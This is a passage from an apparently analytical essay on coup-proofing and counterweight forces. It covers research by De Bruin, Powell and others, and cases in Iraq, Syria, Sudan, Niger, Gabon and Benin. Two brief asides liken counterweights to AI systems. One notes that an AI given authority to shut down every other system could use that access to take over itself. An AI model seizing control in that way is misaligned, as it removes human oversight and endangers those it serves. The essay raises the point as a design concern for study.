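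Saddam's behaviour partly fits McMahon and Slantchev's model of the guardianship dilemma, in which a serious foreign threat makes it safer for a ruler to have a strong army. He relaxed his controls when Iran seemed likely to win, and soon after the ceasefire he dismissed much of the Guard's senior leadership. The model does not explain why he waited four years after Iran invaded to relax them. He may have waited partly because military defeat poses little danger at home to a coup-proofed ruler. Sudduth describes research suggesting that such rulers rarely face a coup as punishment for losing.

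### Casualty ratios and other evidence from many wars

Pilster and Böhmelt tested how coup-proofing affected combat deaths in interstate wars from the mid-1960s to 1999. As Sudduth reports, they compared the extent of coup-proofing in each attacker and the defender it fought. The more the attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more of its soldiers died for each defender it killed.

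Comparing the two sides makes sense because a badly led army may do well against one led even worse. This seems to have happened for much of the Iran-Iraq War, when both governments restricted their forces. But Sudduth cites the study as evidence about counterbalancing, so it is more relevant to dividing an army among rival forces than to rotating its officers or limiting its training.

Casualties are also an imperfect guide to how well an army fights. Talmadge notes that an army may lose few men because it is skilful or because it surrenders at once. In the first battle of Faw, Iran suffered roughly three times as many casualties as Iraq but took the peninsula and held it. A casualty ratio would make Iraq look like the better army in one of its worst defeats of the war. Some of these distortions may cancel out over many battles, so the statistics are worth reading alongside case studies.

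Rulers also choose which wars to fight. *Coups and Conflict* (Powell 2012) found that coup-proofing discourages leaders from starting disputes with other states. If rulers who have weakened their armies avoid the wars they would lose most badly, the battles that are fought may understate the harm from coup-proofing.

Sudduth describes a study by Brown and colleagues, using data from 1970 to 2001, which found that coup-proofed states make up for weak armies with alliances and weapons of mass destruction. Saudi Arabia relied on the United States for protection. Iraq used chemical weapons from 1983 onward, and at Faw they helped halt an Iranian advance that Iraqi infantry and tanks had failed to stop. Coup-proofed states may therefore suffer fewer defeats than the condition of their armies would suggest, but they depend on an ally or turn to weapons that endanger many other people.

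### Control without a weak army

The political scientist Dan Reiter replies to this literature that some measures secure control without weakening the army. The Iraqi case supports him on at least one measure, separate command. The Guard fought well in 1988 while still outside the regular army's chain of command. The greater damage seems to have come from the ban on practising together, the fear of talking to other officers and the need to ask Baghdad for permission.

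A small force reserved for the palace is another candidate. When Saddam sent the enlarged Guard to war, he created a Special Republican Guard to protect him in Baghdad, drawn largely from the original Guard. He no longer had to choose between defending the capital and using his best troops at the front, as he had at Mehran. The new force needed only to resist a coup in the city, so he could select its men for loyalty with little harm to the war effort.

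North Vietnam is a stronger example of close political control over an effective army. Talmadge found that its communist leaders intervened in military affairs as much as South Vietnam's rulers did. But the North's leaders promoted competent officers, insisted on hard training and encouraged units to share information. South Vietnam's rulers, who feared coups, mostly did the opposite. They made an exception for the 1st Division, which fought about as well as the North Vietnamese at Hue in 1968 and in Laos in 1971. But the division did no better than other units in the final collapse of 1975, which Talmadge considers probably the strongest evidence against her theory.

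North Vietnam's leaders could take this approach partly because they had little fear of a coup. Sudduth cites a comparison by Biddle and Zirkle, who found that Saddam's much greater fear led him to purge and rotate his officers. The less damaging forms of control may therefore be easiest for the governments that need them least. Saddam is a partial counterexample, since he relaxed his restrictions while people were still trying to kill him, but he did so for only part of the army and only after Iran had captured Faw.

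### Syria in December 2024

The Assad family had ruled Syria for more than half a century without a successful coup when an outside force overthrew it in less than two weeks. On November 27, 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west. They took Aleppo within days, then Hama and Homs. President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia as the rebels entered Damascus on December 8. Much of the army had dissolved without a serious battle, and many soldiers left their uniforms and weapons behind.

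Coup-proofing plausibly explains some of this. Assad had inherited his father's parallel forces and competing security agencies, and an army built this way is poor at improvising a defence when its first line breaks, as the Iraqis were at Faw. Coup-proofing may also have contributed less directly. Powell found that authoritarian rulers who combined heavy coup-proofing with a high risk of a coup were more likely to face an insurgency, and Assad had been fighting one since 2011.

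But the Syrian army had the same coup-proofed structure throughout the civil war, and the regime survived the war's earlier years. Coup-proofing alone cannot explain why the army collapsed in 2024, because the army's structure had changed less than its other circumstances. Thirteen years of fighting had worn out the troops, and the ruined economy had left their pay nearly worthless. Assad's allies had also done much of the fighting for him. By late 2024, Russia was committed to its war in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for Assad, along with Iran's other forces in the region. These losses explain the timing of the collapse better than the army's organisation does.

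Soldiers' expectations probably determined how quickly the army collapsed. Once Aleppo had fallen, a Syrian officer had to judge whether other units would fight, much as officers do in Singh's account of a coup. Family and sectarian ties had helped hold the army together against the protests of 2011, but they gave a poorly paid conscript little reason to die for a government that seemed about to fall. Most of Assad's forces lacked a reason to resist, even though they had their own commands, plenty of weapons and several days' warning after Aleppo.

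## What data from 110 countries show about counterweight forces

Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria are well-known cases of coup-proofing partly because their rulers lasted so long. Other rulers built counterweights and still lost power, such as Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, who created a presidential guard but fell to a coup in 1966. Erica De Bruin's research covers both outcomes, which makes it easier to tell whether counterweights helped rulers survive or whether those rulers would have survived anyway.

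### How De Bruin identified counterweights

*Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021) presents the State Security Forces dataset, which covers 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. De Bruin coded who commands each force, how it is staffed and equipped, and where it is deployed. She used more than 2,200 sources, including government documents, news stories and memoirs by coup participants (De Bruin, *6+1 Questions*, 2021).

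In an interview for Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin described two features of a counterweight. It has a separate chain of command, which may run through an interior ministry or directly to the president, and it has access to the places that plotters need to seize. A frontier police force hundreds of kilometres from the capital lacks that access. De Bruin used case studies to investigate whether a force's members would want to resist a coup, which can't be inferred from either feature.

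Many other studies use an index by Pilster and Böhmelt, based on the number and sizes of a state's armed ground organisations. The usual formula for such an index is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of personnel. If the army has three quarters of the troops and a gendarmerie has the rest, the result is 1.6. The index rises with any sizeable armed force outside the army's command, even if the ruler never intended that force as protection against a coup. Jerg Gutmann, who reviewed De Bruin's 2020 book, wanted the old and new measures compared, because the results for coup success might depend on which one a researcher uses.

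De Bruin notes that her book deals with traditional military coups, not self-coups or insurrections, and with countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States. Her results therefore apply more to a faction that must overcome a rival force than to a president who already commands every force, whether of soldiers or of AI systems.

### Why coups against counterweights fail

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the army with a second force. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin found that military strength correlates only weakly with both coup success and counterbalancing, so it probably doesn't explain the result.

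A counterweight may defeat a coup by limiting contact between officers. Plotters would then have to announce the coup without a prior agreement with the guard and hope that it joins them. More coups would also fail if the guard resisted them for fear of being disbanded, so researchers cannot distinguish the two explanations from the success rate alone.

De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve failed and four successful, to see whether guards resisted mainly because plotters could not coordinate with them or because they feared the new regime. The cases include attempts against Daniel arap Moi in Kenya, King Hassan II in Morocco and Manuel Noriega in Panama. The evidence pointed mostly to fear. If coordination was the main obstacle, plotters in failed coups should have been unable to reach the guard's officers or should have misjudged the officers' loyalties. If fear mattered more,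 the guard should have fought even when its officers knew about the coup and could have joined it.

The sixteen cases probably understate how hard it is to organise a coup, because they include only coups that were openly attempted. A colonel who gives up because he cannot safely approach anyone in the guard leaves no attempt to study. But if many colonels gave up for this reason, countries with counterweights should have fewer attempts, and De Bruin did not find that they do.

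Other scholars still put more weight on coordination. Mehrl and Choulis (2021), in *The Colonial Roots of Structural Coup-Proofing*, cite work by Böhmelt and Pilster for the view that counterbalancing works by keeping forces separate, even if they are not loyal to the ruler. VanMeter's review in The Strategy Bridge suggests that personal ties to the ruler and poor information during the coup may also have affected what counterweight forces did. De Bruin mentions such factors in her cases but does not test them systematically.

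If De Bruin is right that counterweight forces resist coups because they fear for their jobs and safety, a separate chain of command is of limited use on its own. Gendarmes in Gabon stopped a coup attempt in early 2019, but the Presidential Guard in Burkina Faso attempted one itself in 2015. An AI system under separate command would not have the gendarmes' fears, so its designers would have to give it another reason to resist.

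### Attempts are no rarer, and new forces can provoke them

A counterweight fails to discourage coup plotters and may provoke them. De Bruin found that the odds of a coup attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. Gutmann's research on coups also led him to doubt that counterbalancing is a good way to prevent them.

Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), an earlier study with a global sample from 1961 to 2000, found instead that counterbalancing deters coup attempts. Powell used a selection model, which jointly estimates whether plotters attempt a coup and whether they succeed. This is useful because attempted coups are not a random sample of the coups officers have considered. The two studies cover different years and measure counterbalancing differently, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the statistical method.

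De Bruin's pattern is also the reverse of what Capozza's argument predicts, which is fewer attempts and a steady success rate. Plotters may underestimate how hard the new counterweight will fight, or feel so threatened by it that they accept worse odds.

A simple calculation shows how the threat could have this effect. Suppose an officer gains 1 from a successful coup and loses 1 from a failed one. He attempts a coup only if his chance of success is above 50 percent. Now suppose the president creates a rival force, and the officer will lose 0.4 in budget and status if he does nothing. He will now attempt a coup at any chance above 30 percent, so the army attempts more coups and more of them fail.

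De Bruin also compared new forces by type, and The Strategy Bridge reports that new popular militias and intelligence services increased the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. New presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant relationship with that risk. The finding on intelligence services suggests that rulers take a risk when they add agencies to watch the army. A spy agency may anger officers as much as a militia does, but it usually has few troops to fight them.

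Four cases give some support to this distinction. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba built paramilitary police forces and stayed in power. Modibo Keita of Mali developed a popular militia and fell in 1968. Nkrumah's presidential guard fits less well, since guards showed no clear link with coup attempts in the wider data. Dividing the data by type also leaves fewer examples of each force, so the lack of a significant result for guards does not show that they are safe to create. Stevens also protected himself by disarming the regular army while he built up his Internal Security Unit, which left the army less able to retaliate.

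A counterweight can protect a ruler even if coup attempts stay as common as before, because fewer of them succeed. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years, using Powell and Thyne's data. That is about 4 percent a year, and about half succeeded, so an average ruler has roughly a 2 percent chance each year of losing power in a coup. Suppose a new counterweight halves the success rate but doubles the odds of an attempt in its first year (both effects are invented for illustration). The chance of an attempt rises to nearly 8 percent, a quarter of attempts succeed, and the ruler's risk that year is still about 2 percent. If the odds of an attempt return to normal in the second year, his risk falls to 1 percent. His risk could rise in the first year if the recruits are not yet ready to fight.

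### Rulers who fear coups build counterweights

Rulers may create a second army because they already fear a coup. If a president sets up a guard after hearing rumours of a plot, the plotters may then act as they had already intended. The data would show a new force followed by a coup attempt that the force did not provoke. De Bruin acknowledges in her book that her evidence cannot rule this out.

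A more recent study of autocracies, Kyzym's *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, published online November 2025), found that failed coups did lead to a statistically significant but moderate increase in counterbalancing. Kyzym used new data and a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in counterbalancing after a failed coup with the change over the same period in countries that had none, assuming the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. His two illustrative cases are Sierra Leone and Turkey.

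Kyzym's result makes De Bruin's findings harder to interpret but does not refute them. A failed coup may both leave angry officers who try again and frighten the ruler into building a guard. In that case, the estimated danger of creating a new force is too high. But Kyzym also argues that timing affects whether coup-proofing succeeds. If rulers wait until a failed coup has weakened the army, the estimate could be too low for a ruler who acts at a worse moment.

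The finding about coup success has a similar problem. Frightened rulers often purge officers, raise soldiers' pay and watch the barracks while they build a guard, so some of the effect credited to the guard may come from the other measures. But if the rulers in greatest danger build the most counterweights, a simple comparison would make counterweights look less useful than they are.

Counterweights that exist for reasons unrelated to fear of coups would be useful evidence, and those in former French colonies come close. France had created paramilitary units across its empire for policing and internal security. It did not need them to guard against coups because it guaranteed the colonial governments' safety. At independence, the new governments inherited these units and used them to counterbalance their armies. Mehrl and Choulis found that former French colonies counterbalance more than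 other countries.

These inherited forces do not provide a clean natural experiment, because France also influenced its former colonies in other ways. From 1960 until the mid-1990s, it was willing to intervene militarily in its former African colonies, which could have prevented coups whatever forces the local president had. Studies disagree on whether former French colonies are more or less prone to coups than former British ones.

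Mehrl and Choulis argue that where a new state inherited no paramilitaries from colonial rule, the army was stronger and could deter the government from creating a rival force, or forcibly prevent it. This creates a selection effect, because counterweights are more common where the army was too weak to stop them, and some coups in those countries might have failed anyway. Building a rival force from nothing might also provoke a coup in the dangerous first year. A government that inherits a working gendarmerie avoids that period because army officers are already used to the force.

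### Long rule and constant risk

Albrecht, in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, doubts that a long reign shows a ruler is safe. His data cover coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. The number of coups fell over the period, but the risk of falling to a coup stayed constant during a long reign, even in coup-proofed autocracies. If that risk were 3 percent a year, to use an invented figure, a ruler would have about a 40 percent chance of avoiding a successful coup for thirty years, so some rulers would last that long even though they were never safe.

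Albrecht found that plotters strike either soon after a change of ruler or after so many years that the ruler has become a lame duck. They succeed more often when the central military leadership supports them. He argues that coup-proofing keeps rulers in office longer by ending cascades of coups, in which each new ruler falls before he can secure his position, but does not necessarily make officers less willing to attempt a coup.

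This fits De Bruin's finding that counterweights do not deter attempts, and it may explain some of her disagreement with Powell. If a counterweight defeats one coup, the country avoids a change of ruler and the dangerous months that follow. Over several decades, this could lead to fewer attempts even if the counterweight never deterred any officer.

Albrecht's claim that the risk stays constant over a ruler's reign is harder to reconcile with De Bruin's finding that coups fail more often when the ruler has a second force, because a ruler who faces the same number of attempts and defeats more of them should be safer. But a constant risk can still be lower than it would have been without the second force. Mehrl and Choulis list later work by Albrecht and Eibl among the studies that found counterbalancing makes successful coups less likely. Albrecht's argument is therefore a better objection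 to the claim that coup-proofing removes the danger than to the claim that it helps.

### Rebellion in the provinces

Coup-proofing can also encourage rebellion far from the capital. *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* (Powell, 2017) argues that a coup-proofed ruler often has a capable force in the units that protect him, but will not send them away while he fears a coup. Rebels in the provinces then face only the neglected regular army.

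Powell tested this on 107 authoritarian countries from 1971 to 2011. He looked for the start of conflicts that caused at least 25 battle deaths in a year, leaving out those that were really coups. He measured coup-proofing with Pilster and Böhmelt's index, which runs from 1 to 5.6 in his data, and estimated each country's coup risk from its wealth, growth, political system, military and time since the last coup. In his basic model, one more point on the index changes the logarithm of the odds of a new conflict by

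−0.298 + 0.775 × *R*,

where *R* is the predicted probability of a coup attempt multiplied by ten. When *R* is zero, the effect is statistically indistinguishable from nothing. At a coup risk of 10 percent, one more point multiplies the odds of conflict by about 1.6, and at 20 percent by about 3.5. Powell calculates that an otherwise typical country scoring 3 on the index has a 1.5 percent chance of a new conflict when coup risk is low. The chance rises to 2.7 percent when coup risk is 10 percent, and to 5.8 percent when it is 20 percent.

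The standard error on the 0.775 estimate implies a 95 percent interval from about 0.11 to 1.44, so the effect of coup risk could be slight or nearly twice the estimate. When Powell compares each country only with itself over time, which leaves 45 countries, the estimate rises to 0.914, but the interval widens and just includes zero. He still counts this result as significant because he uses a one-tailed test, meaning he tests only for an effect in the direction he predicted. The evidence favours his argument, but less firmly than it would appear from the predicted probabilities alone.

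Iraq in 2014 illustrates the reluctance Powell describes. Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki had taken direct control of the special operations force and worked to expand it from about 4,500 to 10,000 men. That summer, as many as two army divisions, up to 30,000 soldiers, fled from about 800 Islamic State fighters. In August, amid rumours of a coup, Maliki deployed elite troops around Baghdad. Powell thinks the Islamic State threatened the provinces much more than it threatened Maliki's hold on the capital, so Maliki had reason to keep his best troops close.

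### Coups that turn into civil wars

Civil war can also start in the capital, between forces meant to balance each other. Powell left coups out of his conflict data, so this danger is separate from the one he measured. De Bruin (2016) wrote in *How Coups Escalate to Civil War* that about a quarter of civil wars begin with splits in the security forces after a failed coup. She argued that escalation is most likely where several independent forces are stationed near the centres of power.

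Her later data supported this. Coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but an armed counterweight makes one more likely. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that became a civil war. Using the same country removes many differences between the cases, though much can change in two years. A more recent example is Sudan, where the army and a rival force went to war in April 2023.

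This danger would be hard to remove without losing the protection, because both depend on the same features. A force stationed in the capital with its own command and a reason to fight can stop plotters from quickly taking the palace, but if they do not give up, it can also fight them for months. A ruler may prefer a civil war to losing power at once, but most of those killed will be other people. The Dominican coup of 1963 removed an elected president without bloodshed. A counterweight willing to fight for him might have saved his government, or it might have started the civil war of 1965 two years earlier.

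## Counterweights in Sudan, Niger and Benin

Three African presidents recently each relied for protection on an armed force near the capital that did not take orders from the regular army. In Sudan, the force helped remove the president and later went to war with the army. In Niger, it took the president prisoner. In Benin, it fought off soldiers who had come to seize the president.

### Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

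Omar al-Bashir seized power in Sudan in a coup in 1989 and had good reason to fear another. In 2013 his government organised militias from the western region of Darfur into the Rapid Support Forces (RSF). Many of the men came from the janjaweed, militias that had attacked villages across Darfur for the government in the early 2000s. The RSF's commander was Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, a former camel trader known as Hemedti. A 2017 law placed the force under Bashir's direct authority, and he reportedly called Hemedti "Himayti", meaning "my protector".

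The RSF had most of the features Quinlivan looked for in a parallel force. Its line of command bypassed the general staff, and its fighters had few ties to the officers from the Nile valley who ran the army. But it also had an income that Bashir did not control. The RSF took over gold mines in Darfur, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) paid for fighters it sent to Yemen.

Protests over the price of bread spread through Sudan from December 2018, and on April 6, 2019 a crowd set up camp outside the army's headquarters in Khartoum. RSF units were in the capital, but Hemedti did not use them to save Bashir. On April 11 the heads of the security forces removed Bashir, and within days Hemedti was deputy leader of the military council that replaced him. On June 3, RSF fighters led an attack on the camp that killed more than a hundred people. Hemedti therefore probably held back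 in April more because Bashir's prospects were poor than because he objected to shooting protesters.

Under a deal signed that August, soldiers and civilians shared power. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of the army, chaired the ruling council, with Hemedti as his deputy. On October 25, 2021, shortly before a civilian was due to become chair, the two men dissolved the government and their troops arrested the prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok. Each force could have resisted the other, but a counterweight does not prevent a coup that its own leaders expect to benefit from. Civilian rule threatened the businesses of both forces and might have brought their commanders to trial.

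The partnership broke down over what to do with the RSF. In December 2022 the generals signed an outline agreement to return power to civilians and merge the RSF into the army. The army wanted the merger finished in about two years, while the RSF wanted ten. They also disagreed about whether Hemedti would answer to Burhan in the meantime.

The length of the merger mattered so much because neither man could trust the other to keep a bargain once their relative strength had changed. Suppose control of the state is worth 1 to each of them, and that a war in 2023 would give each an even chance of winning it at a cost of 0.2. Hemedti can then expect 0.3 from fighting. If a two-year merger would leave him with one chance in ten, a later war would be worth less than nothing to him. Burhan could then break any promise he had made without fearing a war. Hemedti does better to fight at once unless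 he trusts Burhan to go on giving him at least 0.3. A ten-year merger puts the risk on Burhan instead, because the RSF could use its gold to grow while the army waited. (The figures are invented.)

Fighting began in Khartoum on April 15, 2023, and each side accused the other of starting it. The RSF already had many men in the city and quickly occupied parts of the airport and the presidential palace. The army kept its headquarters and had the aircraft. Each force was strong enough to deny the other a quick victory, which is what a ruler wants from a counterweight during a coup. But neither side gave way after the first day, which fits the association between armed counterweights and civil war in De Bruin's data.

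The army recaptured Khartoum in 2025, helped by the defection of Abu Aqla Kaikel, a commander allied with the RSF. The RSF gained control of the last of Darfur's main cities that October. By late November 2026 the army was advancing westward through Kordofan, the region between Khartoum and Darfur. But Hendawi (2026), in *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin*, reported that the advance was slow and that the RSF was gaining ground in the south-east. The Rio Times' *Sudan Army Claims New Gains in Kordofan* (2026) reported that no truce had been confirmed. The RSF had accepted a truce proposal a year earlier, but the army had not signed it.

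ABC News' *Tide shifts in Sudan’s war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (2026) reports nearly 60,000 dead and some 13 million displaced, and adds that aid groups think the true toll could be much higher. The New Arab's *Senior RSF commander defects to Sudanese army as offensive advances* gives an estimate of 200,000 dead.

By then, senior RSF commanders were changing sides almost every week, some with hundreds of fighters. Burhan had offered an amnesty and places in the army within days of the war's outbreak, but the first major defection came only in October 2024. Cameron Hudson, a former American official quoted by ABC News, describes the RSF as largely a tribal alliance held together by money. One commander who left accused Hemedti of giving too much power to his relatives.

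The army also tried to ease the fear that had kept men in the RSF. According to allAfrica's *Sudan's Ongoing War of Defections and Resources*, the RSF had recruited by telling certain tribes that the army was targeting them. Army leaders responded by toning down their language about those communities and promising not to take revenge on them. The fear that leads a guard to resist a coup can also keep it fighting long after the ruler it protected has gone, so the army had to make surrender safe. This may allow men accused of atrocities to escape punishment.

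### Niger's presidential guard

On March 31, 2021, two days before Mohamed Bazoum was due to become president of Niger, soldiers from an air force unit tried to take the presidential palace. The presidential guard drove them off. On July 26, 2023, the same guard, still commanded by General Abdourahamane Tiani, confined Bazoum to his residence and took power.

Tiani had run the guard since 2011, when Bazoum's predecessor, Mahamadou Issoufou, was president. People close to Bazoum said he was about to replace Tiani. Tiani's prospects had changed much more than the guard's weapons or its position around the palace. In 2021 a successful coup would probably have cost him his post, but by 2023 he may have stood to lose it if the president stayed.

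The rest of the armed forces did not immediately join him. On the first day, the president's office announced that the army and the National Guard were ready to attack the presidential guard if it did not back down. That night, officers from several services appeared on television in support of the coup. On July 27 the army's command declared its support for them, saying it wanted to protect the president and his family and avoid bloodshed between the forces. Tiani proclaimed himself head of state the following day.

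The army's explanation may have been sincere or an excuse for joining the side that seemed to be winning, but it makes sense either way. The army was much larger than the guard, but to free Bazoum it would have had to attack a building with him inside. Capturing a ruler also helps protect his captors from a counterattack, because officers who already dislike firing on other soldiers have another reason to hold back when a rescue could kill him.

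A guard unit close to the ruler can skip much of the work of a coup. An army plotter has to recruit commanders, move troops through the city and get past the guard. The guard's commander already has armed troops lawfully in place, so there would be no unusual troop movement to notice. He also knows where the president sleeps and which gates are open. These advantages allowed Tiani's men to stop the attack in 2021 and later to carry out their own.

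A ruler can put a second guard inside the first, as Saddam did with the Special Republican Guard, but then the inner guard has the best access to him. The ruler can also station the guard further away, which gives plotters a better chance of reaching him first. An AI system with the authority to shut down every other system in a government would pose the same problem. It would need wide access to stop a takeover quickly, and it could use that access to take over itself.

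Gabon's Republican Guard also overthrew the president it protected, on August 30, 2023. Soon after officials announced that President Ali Bongo had won a third term, soldiers said on television that they had annulled the election and dissolved the state's institutions. They confined Bongo to his home, and the guard's commander, General Brice Oligui Nguema, became the country's leader. Bongo's family had ruled since 1967. Oligui was reportedly Bongo's cousin, but recruitment by kinship had not made him loyal.

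An article in the Journal of Democracy places Niger in a wider West African pattern of coups by elite units. Officers from counterterrorism formations overthrew two governments in Burkina Faso in 2022, and special forces that the government had publicly celebrated took power in Guinea in 2021. These cases show that training and favour do not guarantee loyalty. They are weaker evidence that elite units make coups more likely, because leaders of successful coups usually come from units capable of carrying one out.

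### Benin, December 7, 2025

The soldiers who tried to overthrow President Patrice Talon of Benin also belonged to an elite unit. Their leader, Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, commanded the special forces of the National Guard, a branch of the armed forces separate from the Republican Guard, which protects the president. According to the German broadcaster DW, Tigri had once served in Talon's protection detail.

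*REVEALED* (Salifu, 2025) quotes the cabinet's account of the day. At about 2 a.m., mutineers went to the home of General Bertin Bada, who ran the president's military office. Bada escaped, but they fatally wounded his wife. The military command asked the Togbin base in Cotonou, the main city, to send him help, not knowing that the attackers had come from there. When the base was slow to respond, the command ordered Colonel Faïzou Gomina to go there himself, and the mutineers took him hostage. They also seized General Abou Issa, the army's chief of staff, on their second attempt.

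These attacks deprived the army of some of its leaders, but they also warned the Republican Guard. Benin Web TV's *National Guard commander details the December 7 mutiny* summarises an interview with the Republican Guard's commander, Colonel Dieudonné Djimon Tévoédjrè, who said he heard of the attacks on both generals at 2:10 a.m. and put his men on the highest alert. The mutineers reached the president's residence at around five, so the guard had almost three hours to prepare. Both sides had armoured vehicles, and they fought for about forty-five minutes. The guard lost one man and drove the attackers off.

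The mutineers then went to the state television station and announced that they had removed Talon. Loyal troops later forced them out. The remaining rebels returned to Togbin, where the army surrounded them with reinforcements from nearby barracks. Shortly after eleven, the interior minister announced that the coup had failed, although the rebels still held the base. Nigerian aircraft struck their armoured vehicles at the end of the day, and the last rebels fled. Tigri escaped abroad.

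The broadcast persuaded few officers, but the attempt caused confusion. Benin Web TV's *A lieutenant colonel on trial for glorifying crime after a WhatsApp message* (2026) reports the case of an officer who wrote "Congratulations Mr. President" to a WhatsApp group that included Tigri. He told the court that he had seen suspicious movements that morning and telephoned Issa and Gomina to find out what was happening. Neither answered, because the mutineers were holding them both. When he saw an armoured vehicle in his street, he concluded that Tigri had won. Tigri regarded him as a supporter of Talon, so the officer sent the message at about nine to protect himself.

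This account is also the officer's defence against a criminal charge, so he has reason to make his motives sound innocent. Benin Web TV's *The trial of a lieutenant colonel charged with apology for a crime* (2026) adds that he claims to have told a senior officer about his exchanges with Tigri while the attempt was under way. In July the court adjourned the trial until October 5, 2026. If he is telling the truth, he behaved much as Singh's theory predicts. He disliked the plotter and supported the president, but he sided with the plotter in writing because he thought the coup had succeeded. He did not know that the guard had won the battle at the residence about three hours earlier.

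Kidnapping the two commanders therefore removed them from command and also silenced them when other officers would have called to check the plotters' story. So a counterweight cannot rely on the usual commanders to tell undecided units that it is still fighting.

### Why the forces behaved differently

Each force had its own command, so separate command does not explain the different outcomes. The Republican Guard in Benin could resist without waiting for the army, whose chief of staff was a prisoner. But in Niger, the same independence allowed Tiani to act against Bazoum without the army's permission.

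Access to the ruler had more effect on how each attempt unfolded. The guards in Niger and Gabon could capture a president in his own home and leave the army little to fight for. The RSF had men spread across a large city, and in 2023 it faced an army with its own headquarters and leaders, so it could start a battle for the state but could not take all of it at once. In Benin the force with the best access was loyal, so the mutineers had to fight their way in.

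The RSF's gold helps explain why Sudan's war lasted so long. The Saudi National Guard depended on state money, but Hemedti could keep paying his fighters after he broke with the government. An independent income protects a counterweight from a plotter who captures the treasury, but it also takes away one of the ruler's few ways to control it. The guards in Niger and Benin both relied on the state for pay and equipment, so the source of their income cannot explain why Niger's guard turned on its president while Benin's defended its own.

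What each commander stood to lose is a better explanation. Hemedti gained a higher position when Bashir fell, and he risked losing his army when Burhan tried to absorb it. Tiani reportedly faced dismissal. There is no sign that Tévoédjrè expected to lose his post under Talon, and he had little reason to expect good treatment from the mutineers, who had begun their coup by attacking senior officers in their homes. This fits De Bruin's finding that fear of the new regime drives resistance, though no account of that day includes testimony from ordinary guardsmen about why they fought.

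*Républicaine et professionnelle la démonstration de l'armée béninoise* (2025), an opinion article in Financial Afrik that strongly favours the government, offers another explanation. It argues that Benin shaped its officers' loyalties by choosing a republican guard, which defends institutions, over a presidential guard, which defends one man. Professional norms may well have helped, but the guard's name is weak evidence of this, since Gabon's guard was also called republican.

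A commander's stake can change without anyone outside seeing it, so it is hard for a ruler to judge from a guard's record whether it will stay loyal. After March 2021, an observer could reasonably have called Niger's guard a success because it had defended an elected president under fire. Benin's guard has now done the same once.

### A counterweight outside the country

Officials and analysts disagree about how much Nigeria contributed to the failure of Benin's coup. African Business' *Nigeria flexes muscles with Benin coup intervention* (2025) quotes Nigeria's defence minister, who said his country's prompt response "made sure that the coup failed". Premium Times' *Inside Details of Nigeria's Military Operation That Foiled Coup in Benin Republic* (2025) reports a Nigerian spokesman's claim that the jets helped drive the plotters from the television station as well as the base. The Jamestown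 Foundation's *Benin Coup Plot Tests Cross-Border Counterterrorism Readiness* credits Nigerian air support with keeping the plotters out of the main airport. Benin's cabinet, by contrast, credits its own troops with retaking the station and mentions Nigerian strikes only at the end of the day. Financial Afrik says the army could have crushed the mutineers by mid-afternoon but waited to spare civilians.

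Both governments had an interest in claiming the credit. But Nigeria's claims cover only the television station and the base, and the mutineers went to both after their defeat at the president's residence. So the Republican Guard, rather than Nigeria, prevented Talon's capture. The aircraft had more influence on how the siege ended. Togbin is in a residential area, where a ground assault on rebels who had armoured vehicles could have killed many civilians. The strikes disabled some of those vehicles and made such an assault unnecessary. They may also have convinced any undecided officers that the rebels could not win.

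France played a smaller part, sending a reconnaissance aircraft and special forces. Tévoédjrè told AFP that the French soldiers mopped up after the Beninese army "had done the job" (*French special forces helped Benin after attempted coup*, 2025). The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the regional bloc, announced that evening that it was sending troops from Nigeria, Ghana, Ivory Coast and Sierra Leone. Nigerian soldiers occupied the Togbin base overnight, too late to affect the first coup attempt, though their presence made a second one harder.

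A foreign force has some advantages that a domestic guard lacks. Nigeria's pilots took their orders from Abuja, so Tigri could not order them back to base by capturing Benin's generals. He would also have struggled to recruit them in advance. They were far from Talon's residence and could not easily have deposed him. An outside force can therefore be strong without creating the usual guardianship dilemma, but a government that relies on one gives its neighbour considerable influence.

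Nigeria also had its own reasons to resist the coup. Dzirutwe, Corey-Boulet and Adjoha (2025), in *Nigerian airstrikes helped foil coup attempt, Benin says*, cite an analyst who thought Nigeria feared arms trafficking, damage to trade and hostile neighbours. Obasi, in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria*, adds that President Bola Tinubu wanted to recover the prestige he had lost over Niger.

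In Niger, ECOWAS threatened to use force if the new rulers did not restore Bazoum within a week. They ignored the deadline, and ECOWAS did not invade. The governments of Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war on themselves, and Nigeria's Senate opposed military action. The army had already joined the guard, so ECOWAS troops would have had to fight the country's armed forces while Tiani held the president. In Benin, ECOWAS troops could help a free president and a mostly loyal army to defeat one surrounded unit.

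The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a guide for American officials, concludes that reversing a coup often requires quick action and depends on how much support and control the original leader keeps. Benin met both conditions, while Niger met neither. Foreign help is therefore a poor substitute for a domestic guard, because the guard has to keep the ruler free long enough for intervention to be practical.

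Even a nearby state may decide not to act. When soldiers overthrew the president of Guinea-Bissau in November 2025, Nigeria only condemned the coup, as Dzirutwe and colleagues note. Tinubu responded quickly in Benin partly because he sent forces before Nigeria's legislature had approved the deployment, although African Business says he was required to get its approval first. Lawmakers approved it two days later. Requiring a government to consult others before using force can prevent abuses, but it also slows the response to a coup that may be over in hours.

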